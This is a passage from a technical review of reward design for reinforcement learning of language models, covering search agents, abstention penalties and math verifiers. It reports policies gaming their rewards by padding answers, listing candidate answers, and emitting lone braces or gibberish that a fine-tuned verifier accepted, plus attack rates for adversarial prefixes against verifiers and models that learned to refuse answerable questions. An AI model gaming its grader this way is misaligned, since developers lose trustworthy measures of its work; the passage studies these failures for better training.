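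The researchers trained three open models with GRPO, using a learned metric as the reward and monolingual text with no reference translations. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, scored one of them, LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, on more than 1,400 language pairs, and its average score rose from 57.25 to 67.03 out of 100. The judge had a reference translation, and the researchers gave any output in the wrong language the minimum score, so some of the gain comes from writing in the right language more often. A version of BLEU computed on word pieces also rose, from 17.27 to 19.49. BLEU was not part of the reward, so training did not push the policy to exploit it, which made it a useful independent check on the learned metric.

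## Training question-answering models on exact match, F1 or a judge's verdict

Exact match and F1 should suit question answering better than ROUGE suits summarisation, because answers are short and many questions have only one correct answer. Developers now use both metrics to train search agents, which are language models that look things up before they answer. An agent writes until it produces a search query. The training program then runs the search, adds the results to the agent's context and lets it continue. After one or more searches, the agent puts a final answer between two tags, and the main reward usually depends only on the text between them.

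GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the agent wrote, excluding retrieved passages, so a comparison of three or four words determines whether training reinforces or discourages thousands of tokens of searching and reasoning. *Search-G1* (2026) also points out that a reward for correct answers can't distinguish proper research from searching needlessly and then answering from memory. A judge that sees only the answer has the same limitation.

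Jin and colleagues trained the best-known of these agents, Search-R1, on exact match in 2025. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) lists other agents whose developers used F1 or checked whether the agent's notes contained the reference answer. F1 has since become nearly standard, usually with small additions. In *MemSearcher* (2025), for example, an answer in the correct format earns a reward of 0.1 even if its F1 is zero.

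### Exact match against F1 in Search-R1

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, rebuilt Search-R1 and compared the two rewards directly. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters for 600 steps of PPO, on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. The agents searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks:

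| Model | Reward | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 |
| 7B | F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 |
| 7B | F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 |
| 3B | Exact match | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| 3B | F1 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| 3B | F1 with penalties | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Training on plain F1 gave lower scores than training on exact match, even when the test metric was F1. The gap was 2.5 points for the 7B model but only 0.2 points for the 3B model.

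Xu and colleagues traced the problem mainly to missing answers. During F1 training, the overall score sometimes dropped sharply, and each time the share of questions that the agent answered at all had dropped too. Accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed fairly stable. A missing answer scores zero on both metrics, so a small share of them is enough to produce the result in the table. If the 7B agent trained on exact match had left another 5% of its questions unanswered, its F1 would have fallen from 0.496 to 0.471.

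Over the first 250 steps, before training became unstable, the F1-trained agent's answers were also about 18% longer on average, presumably because F1 penalizes extra words less.

Subtracting 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched, and another 0.1 if it never answered, eliminated the collapse. With these penalties, F1 became the better reward on both metrics and at both sizes.

That reversal is weaker evidence for F1 than it looks. Xu and colleagues didn't add the same penalties to exact match, which might also have gained from them. They also report no repeat runs. When they replaced PPO with REINFORCE, the lead that F1 with penalties had on the exact-match test shrank from 2.4 points to 0.3 for the 3B model, and from 0.7 to 0.5 for the 7B model.

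Nor is the collapse peculiar to F1. With Search-R1's original prompt, which tells the agent to reason inside special tags before each step, an agent trained on exact match also stopped answering. In one example, the question asks when the first Curious George book came out. The retrieved article says 1941, and the agent wrote "1941" over and over in its reasoning without ever giving it as an answer. (The reference was 1939, so the answer would have scored zero anyway.)

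Xu and colleagues didn't test a judge, so their experiment can't show whether one would have done better than either metric.

### The opposite result in a smaller model

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, ran a similar comparison on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model, and found exact match to be the worst reward. They used GRPO with five attempts per question and trained on MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps to answer. Each reward had three runs with different random seeds. The table shows averages at each run's best checkpoint within the first 180 steps, over 51,713 test questions. The last column covers only the four benchmarks with multi-step questions:

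| Reward | Exact match | F1 | Answer contains the reference | Unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.092 | 0.123 | 0.146 | |
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.340 | 0.300 | 22.8% |
| F1 | 0.305 | 0.393 | 0.370 | 12.7% |
| F1, with at least 0.1 for a well-formed answer | 0.307 | 0.389 | 0.353 | 5.0% |

Exact match came last with all three seeds, which would happen by chance one time in 27. But the gap was large for only one of them, and it shrank when that run continued to 310 steps. Training on exact match may therefore start more slowly at this size without giving worse results in the long run.

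Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match gave too few rewards to learn from. Early in training, about 4.5% of attempts matched the reference. If every question had that chance of success, all five attempts would fail on 79% of questions, which would then provide no training signal for GRPO. The real figure would be higher because questions differ in difficulty. F1 still gives failed attempts different scores depending on how many words they share with the reference. The researchers didn't record how often all five attempts at a question received the same reward, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. Sampling more attempts per question might also solve the problem as well as F1 does.

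In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions about long past conversations. They had room for only four attempts per question on a single graphics card. With exact match as the reward, the score for answers was zero at every one of several hundred steps. When they switched to F1, it averaged 0.23 by the fifth step.

Among attempts that used two searches and reached an answer, the small model trained on exact match was the most accurate, at 38.6% compared with 37.8% for F1. It lost overall because it often ran out of room before answering. In the other comparison, F1 lost to exact match, also largely because of missing answers. According to Jayadas and colleagues, the developers of the R1-Searcher agent also found F1 better than exact match at 7B, in a single run. It is still unknown why an agent stops answering under one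 reward and not the other.

### Rewards for containing the reference

Another way to make exact match less strict is to accept any answer that contains the reference. On the space question, this rule would still reject "28 April 2001", because the words are in a different order, but it would give full marks to a list of every date in 2001.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that policies trained on what it calls exact match often learned to exploit the reward by writing excessively long answers, which were more likely to include the correct one. Strict exact match would score these answers zero, so the check probably accepted any answer that contained the reference. *ZeroSearch* switched to F1, whose precision term penalises the extra words.

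Wu, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *MaskSearch*, tested a close relative, token recall, which is essentially ROUGE-1 recall. A 7B model trained on it filled its answers with irrelevant text. They then subtracted a penalty for length:

penalty = 0.2 × log₂(answer length / (8 × reference length)), kept between 0 and 0.8

The answers became much shorter, but the model now listed several candidate answers. The formula allows this because it penalizes length only when an answer is more than eight times as long as the reference, so an answer to the space question can include eight complete dates without penalty. The penalty never exceeds 0.8, so an answer of any length that includes the right date scores at least 0.2, while "unknown" scores 0.

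Wu and colleagues' third reward was a yes-or-no verdict from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared the answer with the reference. The resulting model scored 34.71 points higher than the one trained on plain recall and 19.48 points higher than the one with the length penalty. The same judge appears to have supplied both the reward and the test scores, so these margins probably overstate the model's advantage. However, any reader can see the padding and the lists.

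Some developers apply containment checks to an agent's intermediate steps instead of its answer. In *SIGHT* (2026), the agent marks passages as evidence and receives a bonus of 0.2 if they contain the reference answer, in addition to the F1 of its own answer. The agent can make the bonus more likely by marking more text, but the bonus is small compared with the reward for a correct answer.

*Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision* (2025) describes a reward for mentioning the names that lead to the answer. When its developers counted these names anywhere in an attempt, many failed attempts scored highly, probably because a search can return the right name without the agent using it. Counting only names in the agent's own reasoning separated successes from failures much better. The developers preferred string matching to an LLM because string matching is fast and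 doesn't reward text that merely sounds plausible.

### An LLM judge in place of F1

Wan and colleagues made the most direct comparison between F1 and a judge for search agents. Their agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, searches the live web and can take up to ten turns. They trained it with GRPO on questions from three datasets, using either F1 or a verdict from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an inexpensive Google model, as the reward. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model from the same family, graded the agents' answers to 1,176 test questions from ten benchmarks.

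The judge was the better reward by a wide margin in the learning curves, which average three runs for each reward, but Wan and colleagues don't give a number for the difference. Their main result, a rise from 61.4% to 71.1% correct, combines the judge with three other changes: a different training algorithm, better training questions, and a rule that lets the agent recover from errors during testing. The recovery rule accounts for 1.2 points of the rise, and the judge, the algorithm and the questions together account for the other 8.5.

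Wan and colleagues also listed answers that F1 had scored badly. Besides the wrong dates and names that scored 0.67, they include these:

| Question | Reference | Response | Correct? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré polynomial? | 1 + 3x + 6x² + 8x³ + … | 1 + x + x² + x³ + … | no | 0.82 |
| Which stanza? | 2 | Second | yes | 0 |
| River length? | 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | yes | 0 |
| BAFTA Best Actor 2015? | eddieredmayne | Eddie Redmayne | yes | 0 |
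| How many states? | D | 4 | yes | 0 |
| Who did Ares side with? | the Trojan side | Trojans | yes | 0 |
| How did Dunkin' Donuts help? | a commercial | Through advertisements | yes | 0 |
| Who makes decisions in an autocracy? | one person | Autocrat | yes | 0 |

A few of these failures have little to do with F1. SQuAD's normalisation would delete the comma in "1,472" and raise that score to 0.5. The missing space in Eddie Redmayne's name is an error in the reference, and "D" is the letter of a multiple-choice option. A strict marker might object that "autocrat" only restates the question. Better data and normalisation would therefore reduce the judge's advantage, but wouldn't help with "a commercial" or the polynomial.

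### Whether the test favoured the judge

The training judge and the test judge are both Gemini models. If they share a blind spot, training could exploit it and raise the test score without improving the answers.

The two judges agreed on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. Wan and colleagues checked the other 28 by hand and found that the training judge was wrong on 15 and the test judge on 13. The training judge had accepted four wrong answers and rejected eleven correct ones, while the test judge had rejected 13 correct ones. The cheaper training judge was thus about as reliable as the test judge on these answers, and most of its errors were false negatives, which tend to do less harm in training than false positives.

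But a shared fault would show up as agreement, so examining the disagreements can't reveal it. Wan and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen verdicts of the test judge and report that these strongly agreed with their own judgments. A sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects 1% of answers. Even if all 100 verdicts were right, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%.

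Better evidence comes from a run that used OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano as the training judge. The resulting agent did about as well on the Gemini-marked test. If the gain had come from quirks of Gemini models, an agent trained with an OpenAI judge should have gained less.

This makes a family-specific explanation unlikely. It doesn't exclude weaknesses that most LLM judges share, such as accepting a right answer with unsupported additions, though the short answers in this experiment limit such additions. The F1-trained agent was also somewhat disadvantaged because its training reward differed from the test, although the test was closer to what users want. The experiment didn't include human marking of the two agents' answers, which would settle how much of the difference is real.

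The quality of the questions may matter as much as the choice of scorer. When Wan and colleagues later asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to find ambiguous questions and wrong or incomplete reference answers, it rejected 62% of the original training set. The comparison of the two rewards had used the uncleaned set.

### Other agents trained or tested with judges

Wan and colleagues note that WebExplorer, an earlier agent, was also trained on a judge's verdicts, with the much larger DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Others use a judge only for testing. *SearchGym* (2026), for instance, trains its agent on F1 but uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to measure the agent's success, so that answers that mean the same as the reference get credit.

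Judges have also replaced string matching for factual questions that a model answers from memory. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) considered rule-based rewards unsuitable for such questions and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on a judge's yes-or-no verdicts. With GRPO, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 18.9% to 23.6%.

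The model reached 28.3% when Mao and colleagues changed how it explored. They began some training responses with the first few tokens of another model's direct answer, which steered the policy away from long chains of association. The reward was the same with and without this change. A judge can only score the responses that the policy produces, so an accurate judge doesn't make up for poor exploration. Mao and colleagues didn't train a version on exact match or F1, so the gain can't be credited to the judge.

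He and colleagues checked whether F1 and a judge would rank their memory agents differently. They compared an untrained model with three they had trained on different data, and had Claude 3 Haiku rate the answers from 1 to 5. They concluded that the judge's ranking did not differ systematically from F1's.

The paper's figures only weakly support that claim. On LoCoMo, the model with the highest F1 (0.131) got the lowest rating from the judge (3.22), while the untrained model had the lowest F1 (0.119) but a rating of 3.27. On the other of the paper's two benchmarks, the untrained model again had the lowest F1 but tied for the highest rating. The paper's breakdown by question type also implies a different F1 ranking on LoCoMo, in which the model reported to have the highest F1 comes last, as it does in the judge's ranking. The models' scores were so close that noise could explain any of these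 rankings. All three trained models were trained on F1, so the comparison doesn't show what training on the judge's ratings would have done.

### Why silence can spread when guessing pays

The missing answers in these experiments are puzzling, because right-or-wrong scoring should encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues made this argument in 2025 to explain why language models confidently state falsehoods. If a model's best answer has probability q of being right, answering scores q on average and not answering scores zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. F1 encourages guessing even more, since a wrong date can score 0.67.

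The argument identifies the policy with the highest average reward, but training may not find it. Suppose an agent answers with probability a. Its average reward is aq, and the slope of this with respect to the log-odds of answering is

a(1 − a) × q

For q = 0.4, the slope is 0.1 when the agent answers half the time, but only 0.004 when it answers 99% or 1% of the time. An agent that nearly always answers therefore gets very little encouragement to continue. Each wrong answer also lowers the probability of every token in it, including the tag that opens the answer. Correct answers offset this on average, but only roughly in any one update, because PPO in Xu and colleagues' setup sampled one response per question and relied on a second network's estimate of the expected reward. Once the agent has almost stopped answering, it produces too few answers to learn that answering earns reward. On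 questions it can't answer correctly, q is zero and nothing pushes it towards answering.

This explanation is plausible, but Xu and colleagues didn't test it, and it doesn't account for the difference between F1 and exact match. "Avoidance" may also be misleading, because an agent that repeats itself until it reaches a 500-token limit hasn't decided that it doesn't know the answer.

The remedies work by scoring a missing answer lower than a wrong one. Xu and colleagues' penalty subtracts 0.1 for a missing answer but nothing for a hopeless guess, and *MemSearcher* gives a well-formed wrong answer at least 0.1. Both teach an agent to finish, but they also teach it to make something up when its search has failed. They aren't always necessary, since a small reward for answers that the judge had marked wrong made almost no difference to Wan and colleagues' judge-trained agent.

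A judge that gives grades instead of verdicts can change these incentives by accident. In examples from He and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku gave grades of 2, 3 and 4 out of 5 to three replies that admitted to lacking the information, although the reference contained an answer each time. It gave 2 to a reply with the wrong number of days and 5 to one with the correct television size. If these grades were rewards, with 5 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one, a model that always got 4 for admitting ignorance should guess only when it is at least two-thirds sure. If it always got 3, the threshold would be one-third, and if it always got 2, it should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

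### Penalties for wrong answers

The deliberate way to discourage guessing is to subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ and abstaining earns 0, then answering pays when

q − λ(1 − q) > 0, or q > λ / (1 + λ)

A model should answer when it is more than 50% sure if λ = 1, and when it is more than 82% sure if λ = 4.5. Kalai and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring.

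Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that training on such a rule can instead produce a model that refuses almost every question. Suppose half the questions have q = 0.9 and half have q = 0.2, with λ = 4.5. Answering earns 0.45 on average for an easy question and −3.4 for a hard one. A model that could treat each question separately would answer the easy ones and skip the rest. But the model uses the same parameters for all questions, so training shifts its overall tendency to answer according to the average, (0.45 − 3.4) / 2, or about −1.5. The model therefore stops answering easy questions as well.

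A KL penalty should pull the model back towards its original habits, but it fades along with the reward. Let v be the log-odds of answering and v₀ its starting value. The total slope for a question is

a(1 − a) × [q − λ(1 − q) − β(v − v₀)]

The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward and the penalty, so both vanish as a approaches zero. Because a model that never answers never loses points, the average reward meanwhile rises from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

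Che and colleagues tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B by making the first token of each response a choice between answering and refusing. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The collapse didn't happen when they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions. A single run with a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps and stayed collapsed for about 6,000 more before recovering.

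GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds another distortion. If seven responses in a group of eight abstain, the one that answers gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty λ. Once answers are rare, the model is effectively training with λ = 1, even if the developer set λ to 4.5 so that the model would answer only when at least 82% certain.

Error penalties cause this collapse only when answering every question would lose points on average, which depends on the training questions and on λ. As Che and colleagues point out, TruthRL, an earlier method with λ = 1, reduced false statements without runaway refusal, perhaps because its questions were easier relative to the penalty. For their own experiments, they chose questions that met the condition and had the model refuse with a single designated token. They didn't test refusals in free text.

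Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report a confidence c between 0 and 1. The developer applies the threshold only afterwards, when the model is in use. With Y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term is highest on average when c equals the true probability q. If it were the only reward, a model with accurate confidence could raise its reward by becoming reliably wrong on hard questions, because its average would be 1 − q(1 − q), which is 0.79 at q = 0.3 but 1 at q = 0. Adding 2Y changes the average to 1 + q + q², which always rises with accuracy.

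In three runs with the 1.5B model, this reward raised accuracy from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions the model answered after thresholding rose from 47% to about 80%. These guarantees hold exactly only if a program decides whether each answer is right. If an LLM judge sometimes gives credit to hedged answers, the incentive to report honest confidence weakens in proportion to how often the judge does this.

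## Training on mathematics: answer-matching rules against model-based verifiers

Mathematics suits rewards based on matching rules better than any other subject. The final answer is usually a number or a short expression, and most problems have only one correct answer. A program can also calculate whether two answers that look different are equal, but no rule can do this for phrases like "drug dealers" and "two men".

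A typical rule-based verifier extracts the final answer from a LaTeX box, where the prompt requires the policy to put it. It then strips the formatting and compares the result with the reference. If the strings differ, it converts both to numbers and accepts the answer if the numbers are within a small tolerance of each other. If that fails too, it uses an algebra program to check whether the difference between the two expressions simplifies to zero. These checks accept 0.5 for 1/2 and (−p² + 1)/3 for (1 − p²)/3, both of which exact match would reject.

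Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. OpenAI's GPT-4o decided which answers were correct by comparing them with the references. Two people marked 1,000 examples as well, and their agreement with GPT-4o was nearly perfect (κ = 0.93). On mathematics, all three checkers had a precision of about 99% or more, meaning that nearly every answer they accepted was correct. Recall, the share of correct answers that they accepted, was lower:

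| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL (string matching) | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

The string matcher missed about 14% of correct mathematical answers on average. The other two, which parse LaTeX expressions, missed 7% to 8%. Math-Verify's recall was lower for strong reasoning models than for weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the hard problems that only the stronger models solve, because the answers to those problems tend to be more complicated. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore miss more correct answers as the policy improves.

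### Which correct answers the rules reject

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, checked whether rejected answers were actually wrong. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model attempt each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and marked the results with Prime Verifier, another common checker. It rejected 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two language models reviewed these, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on only one.

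The 38.5% is a share of rejections, so more than a third of the responses that the reward would have treated as failures were correct. The share of correct responses that the checker rejected is smaller. Four attempts at each of 250,000 problems make about a million responses, so if most of them had a boxed answer, the checker missed roughly 10% of the correct ones, which is consistent with the recall figures above.

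These examples come from both papers:

| Reference | Response | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| C(n, 4) | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24 | Formula written out |
| π/4 | 45° | Radians and degrees |
| (−∞, −5) | k < −5 | Interval and inequality |
| 6.46 | 84/13 days | Exact value, with a unit |
| A stopped clock shows the correct time more often. | stopped | Shorter wording |
| 1.27% | 1.3% | Rounding |

Words in the reference or the response were the most common cause, followed by formatting and notation. The last row is debatable, since a strict marker could reject 1.3%.

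Verifiers reject some correct answers because of their formatting. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection was a mistake, so the audit needed no human or model to settle disputes. A string normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math project accepted 95.2% of the rewrites, and a three-stage cascade like the one described above accepted 87.3%. Math-Verify accepted 79.9% with its default settings and 53.8% when set to read plain expressions instead of LaTeX. The two configurations gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the default configuration's failures.

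The simplest kind of checker ranked first in Xin's audit but last in Huang and colleagues', probably because most of Xin's rewrites change only the formatting, while real models also write answers in different mathematical forms. Errors over full stops may also matter less in training than one would expect from the percentages, because a policy can learn to leave the full stop out, much as the policies in Egashira and colleagues' experiment learned to avoid a forbidden format. Gupta and Joshi mention policies that learned to add a box to get past Math-Verify. Xin ran no training, so we can't tell from the audit how much these errors harm it.

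The cascade's numerical stage also produced false positives. Its tolerance was one part in 10,000, so it accepted 10,001 when the reference answer was 10,000. Of the off-by-one answers it checked, it accepted all those with a reference answer of 10,000 or more and none with a smaller one.

### Letting a model recheck the rejections

Since the rules are nearly always right when they accept an answer, the obvious remedy is to have a model recheck only what they reject. Huang and colleagues call this a hybrid verifier. Let p and n be the false-positive and false-negative rates as before, with the model's rates measured only on answers that the rules reject. Then

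n(hybrid) = n(rules) × n(model)

p(hybrid) = p(rules) + (1 − p(rules)) × p(model)

The hybrid accepts any answer that either part accepts, including wrong ones, so it misses a correct answer only when both parts miss it. On DeepScaleR, a dataset drawn largely from competitions, adding a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to Math-Verify raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. The small model alone had a recall of only 77%, because its reasoning sometimes led to the wrong verdict on simple cases.

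They then used several verifiers as rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, a general model not yet trained to follow instructions. Training used GRPO with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty, and each run took about three days on 32 GPUs. The table gives the score at each run's best checkpoint. This is the average over six benchmarks for the two mathematical datasets, and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions, for science.

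| Reward | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Math-Verify, then an off-the-shelf 1.5B model | 57.3 | | |
| Math-Verify, then general-verifier (1.5B) | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Math-Verify, then a 1.5B model fine-tuned for the study | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

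On DeepScaleR, training with the best hybrid verifier scored 2.3 points higher than training with rules alone but took 25.7% longer, and the gap persisted as training continued. Nearly two-thirds of the gap came from two of the six benchmarks, and each verifier had only one run, so some of it could be luck. Lenient marking probably doesn't explain it, because the test scores came from a script based on the Qwen team's evaluation code, which uses its own rules. A policy that had learned unusual ways of writing answers would have lost marks.

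Xu and colleagues got a similar result with TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that they trained to answer "True" or "False" when the rule-based Prime Verifier rejects a response. Early in a run, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong on about 50% of the questions, although the true figure was about 35%. GRPO learns nothing from a question when every response is marked wrong, so the rules wasted a lot of training data from hard questions, including some of the most useful. With TinyV added, Qwen2.5-7B's average on four benchmarks rose from 51.82 to 54.46, and each training step took only 6% longer.

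Most of that average gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the team had chosen because rules misjudge their answers. The score there rose from 58.64 to 68.68, while the average gain on the other three benchmarks was 0.2 points. The rules were also known to fail on the training questions. A model trained only on questions with simple answers, which would be an easier way to avoid the problem, scored just 53.01 on HardVerify-Math.

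All these policies are Qwen models, which makes it harder to tell how much they learned. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families improved little or got worse, and one proposed explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems before. Comparing two rewards on the same model avoids part of this problem, but if random rewards can raise scores this much, a difference of two or three points would need to be replicated on other models.

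### A more accurate verifier that the policy exploited

The last row of the table is surprising because fine-tuning had made the hybrid's small model a better verifier by ordinary measures. Huang and colleagues trained the model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the answers that Math-Verify rejects, average precision rose from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62%.

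To see whether the policy was exploiting the reward, they had GPT-4o mark its answers to 1,000 sampled training problems at each checkpoint, without using those marks for training. With the rules and with the off-the-shelf model, the reward and GPT-4o's marks stayed close. With the fine-tuned verifier, the reward jumped after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's marks fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long runs of gibberish, and the verifier accepted these answers. Benchmark accuracy also collapsed. The 55.6 in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, so a developer who trusted the reward and kept training would have ended up with a much worse model.

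The same thing happened on the other two datasets. On general science, the exploited run's best checkpoint scored 35.9, slightly below the untrained model's score.

The rules offered no protection, despite their near-perfect precision, because the hybrid verifier sends any answer they reject to the model and uses the model's output as the reward. A policy can therefore always have its answer scored by the model, the weaker part of the verifier, by writing something the rules reject, such as a single brace.

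The study used GPT-4o to label the data for measuring accuracy, to supply the judgements for fine-tuning, and as the hidden check, so an error it shared with a verifier would have gone unnoticed. The comparison with human markers used ordinary answers, not the strange ones that appear when a policy exploits its reward. Gupta and Joshi report that GPT-4o itself accepts lone symbols and generic opening phrases 14.6% of the time on average. A small gap between reward and hidden check is therefore weaker evidence than a large one. The collapse is well established because the benchmark scores, which didn't depend on GPT-4o, fell too.

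### Verifiers that classify and verifiers that write out their reasoning

Huang and colleagues went on to attack a range of verifiers directly. They paired 471 problems with nonsense answers of 13 kinds and counted how often each verifier accepted them. An adversarial prefix is an opening that asserts the answer is correct. These are the success rates for four kinds of attack:

| Verifier | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Adversarial prefixes | Answer explanations |
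|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf 1.5B reasoning model | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | 25.5% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | 27.6% |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 30.2% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| xVerify (3B) | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

The paper classes xVerify as a discriminative verifier, which outputs its verdict directly, and the others as generative verifiers, which write some reasoning first. To test whether xVerify's resistance carried over to training, the researchers used it in the hybrid on DeepScaleR. The reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the policy scored 21.7 near the end of training, against 20.4 for the best earlier run. The paper gives no other benchmark results for this run.

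They suggest two reasons for the difference. First, a generative verifier's verdict depends on the reasoning it has just written, and a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. If the reasoning opens by repeating a claim that the answer is correct, a favourable verdict becomes the natural continuation. A verifier that outputs only a verdict writes no reasoning that could be steered. Second, a classifier is trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones, so every example trains it to ignore whatever doesn't bear on that. A generative verifier has to learn to produce whole passages, and may pick up accidental links between an answer's style and the verdict.

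Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't separate them, because xVerify differs from the others in both its training data and its output. Size alone can't explain its resistance, since a version with 0.5 billion parameters was about as robust. Qwen2.5-72B writes out its reasoning and resisted these attacks nearly as well, while its mathematics-specialised version was ten times as vulnerable on average. Writing out reasoning seems to make a verifier more vulnerable to attack, though a strong general model can mostly resist.

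*TinyV* comes closest to a controlled comparison of verifiers with and without reasoning. Xu and colleagues trained a second version of their verifier that analyses the answer before giving its verdict. Policies trained with the two versions performed about equally well, but training took 53.7 hours with the reasoning version and 18.7 hours with the other. The team didn't report how often either version accepts wrong answers, so the comparison provides little evidence about how easily a policy could exploit either one.

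The attack rates also don't explain which verifier failed in training. The off-the-shelf model was about as easy to attack as its fine-tuned version and twice as likely to accept gibberish, yet the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the off-the-shelf model's flaws, but the same policy found flaws in the fine-tuned model. Only the fine-tuned model's prompt included the original question, so fine-tuning may not be the whole cause of the difference. Researchers have since studied the separate problem of predicting which flaw a policy will find.

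### Answers that rules can't check

The case for a model-based verifier is stronger when answers are less like numbers. On the general-science dataset, which includes physics and finance, Math-Verify recognised only 47% of correct answers. The policy trained with Math-Verify still improved from 36.4 to 41.4, which fits the theory that missed answers slow learning without reversing it. Adding general-verifier brought the score to 45.0, 3.6 points higher than with Math-Verify alone. This gain was larger than on either mathematical dataset, but on 198 questions it amounts to only seven more correct answers.

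Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, in *RLLM*, extended the idea by using a large reasoning model as the reward. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B to judge responses written by the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The judge reads the whole response, writes out its reasoning and gives a score of 0 or 1. They then trained the small model on those scores and tested it on five sets of competition problems with easily checked answers. Before this training, the small model averaged 35.20.

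When the training problems were ones that Math-Verify could mark, the choice of reward made little difference. Training with Math-Verify gave a score of 39.63, and training with the judge, which was given the reference answer, gave 40.87. When Math-Verify couldn't validate the answers to the training problems, training with it gave 35.67, almost no improvement, and training with the judge gave 43.24. This second comparison favors the judge by design, because the researchers picked problems on which rules fail. Still, it shows that developers who discard such problems lose the training data that produced the best policies.

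The judge's size explains only part of the gain. An untrained Qwen3-1.7B, given the references, reached 40.70 on the difficult problems when judging a policy that started from the same model. A model with a reference to compare against can usefully grade solutions to problems it couldn't reliably solve itself.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The choice of verifier made little difference on DeepScaleR, where many answers are plain numbers, but a strong model-based verifier was very important when the answers were harder to check. One candidate verifier, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, was correct on 160 of 168 difficult test cases. The small effect on DeepScaleR is somewhat inconsistent with the 2.3-point gain that Huang and colleagues found on the same data, which is another reason to treat that figure as approximate.

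### Why accuracy on fixed answers is a poor guide

The fine-tuned verifier is the clearest case of a better score on fixed data leading to a worse policy. Even a verifier that isn't exploited can be much more accurate on fixed data and improve the policy only slightly. Gupta and Joshi note that xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, but when its developers used it as a reward, it improved on Math-Verify by only 0.8 points.

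Whitehouse and colleagues measured both judge accuracy and policy score for several judges. Training a judge without reference answers raised its accuracy on held-out responses from 70% to 81%, and the resulting policy's score from 41.88 to 43.41. Giving the judge the references raised its accuracy to 92%, but the policy scored slightly lower, at 43.24. They also trained two judges on responses from other models, one weaker and one stronger than the policy's starting model. Both judges became more accurate on the kind of responses they had trained on, but their policies scored 41.08 and 40.41, below the 41.88 obtained with the untrained judge.

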